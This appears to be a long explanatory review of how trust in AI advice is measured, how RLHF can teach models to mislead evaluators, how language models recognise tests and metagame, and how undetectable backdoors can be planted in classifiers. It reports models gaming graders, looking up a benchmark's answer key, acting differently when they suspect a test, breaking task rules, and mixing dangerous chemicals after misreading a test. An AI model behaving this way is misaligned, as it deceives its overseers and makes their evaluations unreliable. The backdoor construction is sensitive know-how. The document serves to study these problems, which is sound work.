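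In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) measured trust with only four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", which people rated from 1 to 7. Their four answers agreed closely (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this agreement and is normally at most 1, was 0.89), so the statements probably measure the same attitude. But that doesn't show that the attitude determines what people do.

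*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, too little to predict reliably who followed the advice.

Miller's main complaint is that we can't judge a trust rating without knowing how good the system is. Suppose a hospital adds explanations to its fracture program and its doctors' average trust rises from 4.4 to 5.1. The increase is good if the program is better than they thought, and bad if it is worse.

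Public surveys ask large numbers of people how much they trust AI, often without naming a particular system. The answers can help predict who will buy a product or support a law, but they are a poor guide to whether the public trusts AI too much. If 40% of people in one country and 60% in another say they trust AI, some may be thinking of a chatbot's recipes and others of software that screens job applicants. Even if they all had the same system in mind, researchers would need to know how well it works to judge which percentage was closer to right. A better question would name the system, the task and the risk, for example "Would you let this program clear your X-ray if no doctor looked at it?" Researchers could then compare the answers with the program's miss rate.

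Trust ratings would also have been a poor predictor of AI use among the eight computer science graduate students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, who trusted human experts more but relied on AI more. They called AI weak at mathematics and prone to making things up, but it was available at two in the morning. One admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Reliance was self-reported, so the study is better evidence about motives than about behaviour. It does suggest that making an AI system seem less trustworthy might not make students use it less.

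### Watching what people do

Researchers measure reliance by counting how often people agree with a system, switch to its answer, check it or hand a task over to it. Ferrario and Loi draw on an account in which trust means relying on something without monitoring it, which makes checking the most important of these measures. But researchers have to be careful about what they count as a check. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more.

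Handing over a task is the clearest sign of trust. Miller describes a "trust fall game", named after the exercise in which someone falls backwards and hopes colleagues will catch them. Participants first get to know a machine, then choose for each new problem whether to solve it themselves or accept the machine's answer without seeing it.

Agreement is the easiest thing to count and also the most misleading. Suppose a trainee reads 100 difficult X-rays and decides whether each bone is broken. She then sees the fracture program's answer and may change her own:

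| Her first answer | Program's answer | Cases | What she does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 54 | Keeps her answer | 54 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 21 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |

The trainee's final answer matches the program's in 87 cases, but this overstates her reliance, because in 60 of them she had given the same answer before she saw the program's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on how people's view of their own ability affects their reliance, therefore looks at the cases where the person and the system disagree at first. It defines the "switch fraction" as the share of these in which the person adopts the system's answer. The trainee does so in 27 of 40, or about 68%. This measures her reliance better than the number of matches, but it counts a switch to a wrong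 answer the same as a switch to a right one.

### Two ratios

Schemmer and colleagues separate the two kinds of switch. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person follows right advice after starting out wrong:

RAIR = 21/30 = 0.70.

Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person rejects wrong advice after starting out right:

RSR = 4/10 = 0.40.

Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both ratios, the first for following good advice and the second for rejecting bad advice. Someone who always followed the program would score 1 and 0, and someone who always ignored it would score 0 and 1. Reporting only one ratio would therefore make blind faith or stubbornness look like good judgement.

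The trainee hardly distinguishes right advice from wrong, although her 0.70 looks respectable. She switches in 70% of the cases where the program is right and in 60% of those where it is wrong. If she had switched at random in 27 of the 40 cases, her ratios would have averaged 0.68 and 0.32.

The program still helps her, since she is right 79 times with it and would have been right 64 times without it. But the program alone would have been right 84 times. Rejecting its advice gains her 4 correct answers and loses her 9. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the system together do better than either would alone, so her reliance is not appropriate by their standard.

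The researchers tested the ratios with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each person judged 16 reviews, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Half also saw which words had influenced the AI. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right about only half of them.

Without highlighted words, people switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (an average RAIR of 0.30), and in about 28% of those where they were right and the AI was wrong (an average RSR of 0.72, which counts the cases where they kept their answer). People seem to have rarely changed their minds, which is a simpler explanation of the RSR than Schemmer and colleagues' view that they were good at spotting wrong advice. With highlighted words, the switching rates were about 39% and 31%,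 so the highlighting may have helped people a little to tell good advice from bad. Neither group's final accuracy was significantly better than people's accuracy alone.

People who trusted the AI more followed more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was equally accurate for everyone, so its accuracy can't explain why some people trusted it more than others. The measurement may also affect the result, since people had to answer before they saw the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues think the RAIR may have been so low because people clung to their first answers. In ordinary use, most people see the AI's answer before they have formed their own.

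Other experiments show why researchers need both ratios. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people followed more right advice when explanations included examples than when they were based on features of the case. But people who saw examples resisted less wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall score can rise this way if explanations make people follow more advice, right or wrong, and most of the advice is right.

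### The wrong amount or the wrong cases

A person can lose accuracy by following a system too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure these losses separately. They compare a person's actual score, B, with three others:

- R<sub>0</sub> is the score from always following the AI or always following one's own first answer, whichever is better.
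- R is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who chooses between the two answers in each case using everything the available information reveals about which is more likely to be right.
- R<sub>m</sub> is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does when the two disagree.

The losses are then

reliance loss = (R − R<sub>m</sub>)/(R − R<sub>0</sub>),

discrimination loss = (R<sub>m</sub> − B)/(R − R<sub>0</sub>).

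Dividing by R − R<sub>0</sub> compares each loss with the most that combining the two answers could have gained.

Suppose 27 of the trainee's 40 disagreements with the program concern wrists, and the program is right in all 27. The other 13 concern hips, where the program is right 3 times and she is right 10 times. An ideal decision-maker would follow the program on wrists and the trainee on hips, and would be right in 91 of the 100 cases, compared with 84 for someone who always followed the program.

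The trainee follows the program in 27 of the 40 disagreements, as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so her reliance loss is zero. But she follows it on some of the wrong X-rays and is right only 79 times, so her discrimination loss is (91 − 79)/7, or about 1.7.

A colleague with the same first answers never follows the program on hips and follows it on only 17 of the 27 wrists. He is right 81 times, the best anyone could do while following the program so rarely. His discrimination loss is therefore zero, and his reliance loss is (91 − 81)/7, or about 1.4. Telling him how accurate the program is on wrists might be enough to correct his under-reliance. The trainee needs to learn to treat the program's answers on wrists and hips differently, and a single accuracy figure wouldn't teach her that.

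Guo and colleagues measure losses in points rather than in errors because some errors lose very few points. If a doctor and a program are about equally likely to be right, it hardly matters whether she follows the program. The usual definition of over-reliance does not distinguish this case from one where the program was almost certainly wrong. It can also count bad luck as over-reliance, because following advice that was 95% likely to be right was sensible even if the advice turned out to be wrong.

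Researchers can use this method only when they know the right answers and can decide how serious each error is. They can't use it for open-ended decisions such as the one facing Benk and Sokol's hiker, but they can use it for many judgments about X-rays, loan applications and code.

### What the experiments have found so far

Raees and Papangelis's review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, covers 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Ten of the studies used the RAIR and nine used the RSR. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, a single number that depends on the person's skill, the system's skill and how the person used the system.

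Of the studies that tried to improve reliance, Raees and Papangelis count seven with a positive effect, five with a negative effect and six with no clear effect. Asking people to think harder or giving them a second opinion tended to help. Showing them similar examples, the features behind an answer or the AI's uncertainty made no clear difference. Some of these null results may hide two opposite effects, as in the experiment where examples helped people accept correct advice but made them worse at rejecting wrong advice.

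In 20 of the 22 studies, people answered before they saw the advice and again afterwards. Researchers need the first answer to calculate the ratios, but asking for it may reduce over-reliance, because people have to think about the problem first. The figures may therefore understate over-reliance among people who read a chatbot's answer straight away.

Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, often online workers, and about a third used a simulated AI system. The stakes were often low. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents per correct answer on top of a fixed €5.83. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth more to them, so doctors may be more careful with patients than online workers are with hotel reviews. But doctors are busy, and a half-hour experiment can't show how a year of mostly good advice affects their vigilance.

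Most of this research also concerns tasks where the AI gives one answer and the person accepts or rejects it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a business plan may keep half of it, rewrite a quarter and overlook an error in the rest. The ratios don't cover this, and Raees and Papangelis think such uses may need different measures.

### When training rewards approval

The systems in these experiments gave good or bad advice, but nobody had trained them to win people over. Developers do train chatbots on human approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This training can reward wrong answers that sound right if people sometimes approve of them.

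Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. One read long passages, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF training.

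| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded by a model of ratings for this task | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, rewarded by a model of general chatbot ratings | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

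Approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while the share of correct outputs barely improved. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

Training had made the models' outputs harder to judge. The trained question-answering model's answers contained more convincing made-up evidence, such as statistics that weren't in the passage. Wrong programs from the trained programming model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas those from the untrained model usually failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests. The evaluators hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

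In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether normal training would do this. They found that the original study's code cut each passage so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model never saw the passage, so training could reward persuasive arguments but had little way to reward correct ones. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off.

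Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row of the table, using passages of normal length and a newer model that wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the gain came from access to the passage. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators often lack information too. The published paper does not mention this design choice.

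The re-examination covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. It greatly weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, though Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback. Whatever made the model persuasive, the re-examination does not overturn Wen and colleagues' finding that evaluators who were trying hard, and earned more for correct judgements, accepted many more of its wrong answers.

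The result also matters for public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use such votes to evaluate, train and advertise their models, although many voters are anonymous and spend about a minute on each comparison. Once developers train on the votes, a model's score may rise because the model is better or only because it is more convincing.

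### What a sound measurement needs

Miller sets out four requirements for an experiment on whether explanations, or anything else, make people's trust match a system's quality. Participants must do a task with a measurable result. They must risk something if they trust wrongly, and know that they do. They must be able to choose whether to rely on the system. The researchers must also vary how good the system really is, because otherwise they can't tell whether trust follows quality.

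In one design that Miller recommends, people try two systems, one of which the researchers have made worse, for instance by adding random errors. Half the people start with the better one, so that the order doesn't bias the result. They then choose which system will handle each new task, without seeing its answer first. In another design, each person tries only one system and chooses whether to hand over the task or do it themselves.

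Suppose a hospital uses the second design to compare two kinds of explanation for its fracture program. Some doctors work with a good version of the program and others with a poor one. The figures here are invented, and show the share of X-rays that doctors hand over:

| | Good version | Poor version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Explanation A | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
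| Explanation B | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

If the hospital tested only the good version of the program, it would choose A, because doctors hand over the most X-rays with A. But A raises trust in the poor version just as much. With B, the doctors' trust depends much more on how good the program is. A trust questionnaire at the end would show whether they also feel more trust in the good version.

Wen and colleagues' experiment is a reason to add a third version of the program, as inaccurate as the poor one but trained to sound convincing. If doctors hand over 30% of their X-rays to the poor version and 60% to the convincing one, then explanation B protects them from a poor program only when nobody has trained the program to win their approval.

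## Whether behaviour under test predicts behaviour in use

A hospital can compare a good and a poor version of its fracture program because the program gives the same answer to an X-ray whether or not anyone is testing it. A language model may behave differently under test because its input can include signs of the test, such as a company that doesn't exist or a password left conveniently in plain view. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Evaluation Differential* that this needn't involve awareness in any philosophical sense.

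In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web-research test called BrowseComp, inferred from the wording of the questions that they came from a benchmark. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it. A score obtained this way is poor evidence of how well the model would research an ordinary user's question, which has no answer key.

### Evaluation awareness and metagaming

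Evaluation awareness, or recognising a test, is a form of what OpenAI and Apollo Research call metagaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the task presents. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and even if it is wrong about what earns a reward. For example, an agent that follows instructions only because a monitor might catch it breaking them is metagaming, even in real use.

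Metagaming can lead to good or bad behaviour. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of groups of coding agents, describes an agent that had to bid for working time after its deadline had passed. It reasoned that the scenario was probably a test of whether it would make up a workable bid, and it honestly declared zero. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray-looking block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

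Metagaming can grow during training even if nobody intends it. While OpenAI trained o3 to be more capable, the share of answers in alignment tests that mentioned this kind of test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of the training included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth, because metagaming also increased in a test where the length of the reasoning barely changed. Working out what earns a reward is useful on almost any training task, so OpenAI suspects that heavy reinforcement learning may generally favour metagaming.

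### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to check whether a model suspects a test is to read what it writes. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. A language model scanned the transcripts for mentions of testing, and people checked the ones it flagged. When the models reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. These rates depend on how researchers treat repeated attempts, because the auditing model could rewind a conversation when the model being tested became suspicious.

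When metagaming appears less often in a model's answers, the model may have stopped suspecting tests or stopped writing its suspicions down. In an OpenAI test that puts a model under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers late in o3's capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether o3 acquired better reasons for honesty or learned not to mention the old ones. Simple word searches can also miss metagaming, because models came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging them.

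Researchers can also ask models directly, as Souly and colleagues did by showing them pairs of transcripts and asking which was more likely to come from a test. When one transcript was a real coding session and the other a simulation of the same sort of everyday task, most models did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models were better at identifying the sabotage scenarios, so a realistic setting is not enough if the task itself looks like a test. This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which may overstate how often it would do so unprompted. Souly and colleagues add that suspicion caused by the task need not invalidate the result if the same task would cause the same suspicion in real use.

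Internal readouts, like the probes and lenses used to detect deception, can pick up a model's recognition that it is being tested even when the model doesn't state it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic used one such tool, a natural language autoencoder, and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming test and 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Like probe results, these figures don't show whether the models acted on this recognition.

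### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The argument rests partly on the models' results in alignment tests, and the report acknowledges as a weakness that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a model might, for example, do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic, but it also intends to keep other lines of argument in its safety case.

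Anthropic tried to measure whether Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affects what it does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the readouts link a particular choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

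A score of 6 is evidence of more than recognition, but it doesn't show whether the choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made. The model might have declined to leak a file because it suspected a trap, or leaked it because it thought the file was fictional. The post's criticism is that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect, and that confusing wording makes even the 43% hard to interpret. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may notice tests but should behave the same way regardless, and the 43% can't show how far it falls short of that.

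If the model misbehaved in 2% of the audited conversations, its rate without awareness of the test could be anywhere from zero to 45%. It would be zero if awareness caused all of the misbehaviour, and 45% if awareness prevented misbehaviour in all of the 43% of conversations where it was found. The 43% figure does not narrow this range.

### Changing what a model believes

To find out how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in 2025 with models they had trained to avoid covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. The training had cut o3's covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written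 reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model sees no sign of a test.

A model may not believe a claim just because a researcher puts it in the instructions. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed models' beliefs by training them on invented academic papers, news articles and textbooks. In the basic version, these documents described whether graders reward Python code that builds lists with comprehensions, which are compact expressions, or with longer for-loops. If a model writes more comprehensions after reading that graders reward them, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have concluded that users like them, or be using them more just because it has read a lot about them.

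To separate these explanations, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on opposite stories. One copy learned that the grader rewards comprehensions while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers loops. The other copy learned the reverse. They then calculated

grader gap = c<sub>1</sub> − c<sub>2</sub>,

where c<sub>1</sub> is how often the first copy uses comprehensions and c<sub>2</sub> is how often the second does. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that sided with the other authority would have a negative gap.

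The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3 during capability training, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. The gap was 86 points in one that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in grading, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

One test applied the method to honesty. In it, a model has to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the task without it. Whether the late version of o3 behaved honestly depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task by any means. The early version's behaviour depended much less on this belief. Both versions predate o3's safety training, so the effect in released models may be smaller or larger. Still, a model that keeps its promises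 because it thinks the grader rewards honesty can get the same score as one that would keep them anyway.

### Comparing tests with real use

In a study published on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models heeded warnings when acting as coding agents, and looked for comparable situations in anonymised records of real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

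People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect systems to behave better when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did in laboratory emissions tests. Hsu and Arnesen attribute the opposite result to models often misunderstanding the test. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but what they thought the test was for mattered more. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about heeding warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. The mistake is understandable, since a warning in a file can look like an instruction planted by an attacker, which a careful agent should ignore.

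The warnings that are easiest to misread may also be the easiest to overlook, so these two success rates don't prove that the wrong guess caused the failures. OpenAI claims only that, in its experiments, how a model interprets the test helps explain the gap.

The models also mentioned being tested in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases. In March, OpenAI had confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations. The two studies used different models and methods, and Hsu and Arnesen chose real cases that resembled a safety test, which may arouse more suspicion than ordinary work. They acknowledge that the matching was approximate, so some of the gap between the tests and the real cases may come from differences between the tasks.

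Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in production, which makes the test useful for comparing them. But the gap between test and production varied by up to 27 points from one model to another. For example, model A could heed 60% of warnings in the test and 70% in use, a gap of 10 points, while model B heeds 45% in the test and 82% in use, a gap of 37. Someone choosing by the test would pick A, though B heeds more warnings in use. A small lead in the test is therefore weak evidence of a lead in use, and with only six models, it is uncertain whether even a large lead can be trusted.

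A study of robot control suggests that a model can also act more safely when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a danger. In one scene, the operator asks the robot to put everything that needs to stay cold in a fridge meant for reagents, and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Alt warns that if this pattern is general, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in use.

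Suspicion may not explain the difference between the 24% and the 39%, because both figures appear to combine all the settings, and suspicion and unsafe behaviour each varied by setting. Across the models whose reasoning was visible, suspicion appeared in 19% of the episodes that required a single answer and 6% of those in which the model controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 2% of episodes in chat and 80% of episodes when controlling a simulated arm.

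An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 20% of 400 single-answer episodes and 70% of 200 control episodes, whether or not it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 160 of the single-answer episodes and 20 of the control episodes, it acts unsafely in 26% of the episodes where it suspects a test and 41% of the rest. That is about the difference Alt found, although suspicion has no effect in this example. Comparing episodes within each setting would help show whether suspicion has an effect.

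A test can also mislead without any evaluation awareness, as the rise from 2% to 80% shows. Alt's three models with publicly available weights all became much less safe when controlling a robot instead of just talking about one, while the three closed models did not. A company that tested DeepSeek's model only in chat would have badly misjudged how safely it would control a robot.

Alt also found a case in which suspecting a test didn't help a model because it guessed the test's purpose wrongly, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study. An operator asked for a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contained bleach and hydrochloric acid, which give off chlorine gas when mixed. DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then decided that the test probably called for mixing them, and did so.

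### Limiting what a test can support

Since the gap between test and use can run in either direction, nobody can correct for it by marking every score down. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring it separately for each behaviour and limiting developers' claims accordingly. They define the Evaluation Differential as

ED = P<sub>T</sub> − P<sub>D</sub>,

where P<sub>T</sub> is the rate of the behaviour in test-like conditions and P<sub>D</sub> is its rate in conditions like those of real use, or deployment. The tasks should match as closely as possible, and the model version and the scoring must be the same.

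An average score over an equal mix of test-like and use-like conditions can't show whether a model behaves differently in the two, however many results go into it. A model that always behaves well in test-like conditions and always badly in use-like ones has the same average as a model that behaves well half the time in both.

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort claims into four types:

| Type | When it applies | Example |
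|---|---|---|
| Stable | The claim is that something happened in the test, or that the rate in use is on the safe side of the test result | "These six models heed warnings at least as often in use as in the test" |
| Degraded | The claim states a rate in use, but behaviour in the test differed | "These models heed 46% of warnings in use", from their overall success rate in the test |
| Inverted | The test result meets a limit that real use exceeds | "The model schemes in at most 10% of cases", when the rate is 5% in tests and 25% in use |
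| Undetermined | Nobody can estimate the difference | A claim about a situation that exists only as a test |

In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, as its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains. It kept the estimate at "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepts that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

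An auditor would first have to define "low" as a number, for instance that the model takes a seriously harmful, unauthorised action in at most one in 10,000 internal tasks. If the audits had found one such action in 20,000 tasks, the claim would be true if the rate in use were no more than twice the audit rate. Audits try to provoke misbehaviour, which raises the audit rate, but the model's awareness of being tested may lower it, and the 43% doesn't show by how much.

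The audits therefore don't show whether the claim is true. Anthropic could still report what the model did under audit conditions, and it has other evidence, such as monitoring of internal use. To test the claim further, the auditor would repeat a sample of the audit tasks under conditions as close as possible to real internal work. The auditor would also remove suspicious details one at a time to see which ones change the model's behaviour.

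The proposal's main weakness is that calculating the difference requires P<sub>D</sub>, which the test was supposed to predict. An estimate from one version of a model may not hold for the next. Developers might also train a model to ignore a published list of suspicious details without making it behave consistently elsewhere. The proposal is still useful as a rule about the burden of proof. A developer with evidence that a model recognises its tests would have to measure the effect before claiming the results apply to real use.

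### The case for and against relying on tests

Defenders of testing have more evidence than the ranking of six models. After a long-running model failed during internal use, OpenAI paused that use and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI says that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Williams and colleagues found that deployment simulation usually predicts whether a common fault will become more or less frequent. Souly and colleagues' everyday coding tasks show that a good simulation can still pass for real work.

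Critics reply that such results may not last, since OpenAI itself warns that newer models are better at spotting artificial settings. Test awareness may also become harder to detect. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the written reasoning of Mythos and Opus 4.7, which may have taught the models to leave signs of this awareness out of their reasoning.

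Rule-breaking can also make a model's ability hard to measure. METR tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts that broke the rules as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

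Even good forecasts of common faults, such as ignored warnings, are weak evidence about rare, deliberate acts such as sabotage. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of their four models, but they acknowledge that a model might attempt sabotage only when it is highly confident of not being caught.

Paired measurements could settle much of what remains uncertain. Researchers would give several generations of models the same tasks, scored the same way, in a test and in live use, and record both stated and internal signs of awareness of being tested. They would also train copies of each model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and run those copies in both settings. For safety, the live setting for these copies would have to be an imitation that they can't distinguish from real use.

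| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The gap stays about the same across models and generations | Developers can correct test scores for it |
| The gap changes but the ranking of models holds | Tests can compare models but can't give the rate of misbehaviour in use |
| Neither the gap nor the ranking is stable | A good score is weak evidence, though failures are still worth investigating |
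| Beliefs about the grader change behaviour in tests but not in use | Making the purpose of a test harder to misread, or the test harder to recognise, may help |
| Beliefs about the grader change behaviour in both | Good behaviour in use may also depend on what the model thinks earns approval |

Comparing a model's behaviour in tests and in use is practical when the behaviour is common. If a model heeds about half of all warnings, 770 cases in each setting are enough to estimate the difference between the two rates to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence. But if a fault occurs once in 100,000 replies in tests and twice as often in use, researchers need more than two million replies in each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. And no developer would let a model commit a catastrophic act in live use to complete the comparison.

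## Whether checks find a flaw that was hidden on purpose

Researchers can estimate a check's detection rate by planting a flaw in a model and counting how often investigators find it without being told what it is. The results so far are mixed. Cryptographers have also proved that a skilled supplier could, in theory, hide some flaws from any practical test.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

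*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the company built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants. The accuracy check won't expose the backdoor, because ordinary applications almost never contain the change that triggers it.

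The company can hide a backdoor in any classifier if the bank can only send applications to the model and read the answers. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model gives the same answers as the original unless an application carries a valid signature, so the bank would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the two models differ. Reading the weights wouldn't help the bank forge one, though it might reveal that the model checks signatures.

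When the bank can read the weights and the training data, the proof covers far fewer models. It applies to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the rest. The company uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test (roughly, one that finishes in a practical amount of time) can then tell the altered model from one trained honestly, so passing such a test is no evidence against a backdoor.

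The theorem describes what a dishonest supplier could do. It is not evidence that any model in use contains such a backdoor, or that ordinary training produces one by accident. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their second result a proof of concept because most networks start with random weights but then go through much more training. They leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that training.

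An attacker who has less control over the training can hide less. One common attack adds mislabelled examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted only through labels can't have cryptographic protection. If the attacker's examples teach the model which inputs should set off the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

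The defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and someone with no reason to suspect one is unlikely to have any. Kaneko's proof is about working out the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not overturn the 2022 results, because those backdoors enter through the random numbers or the weights.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

A bank may be able to disable a backdoor it can't detect. One method is to train the model a little more, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a supplier can rewrite any network so that further training of the usual kind leaves it unchanged. They also consider averaging the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each application. This works if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but a supplier who knows how large the alterations will be can design the backdoor to withstand the averaging.

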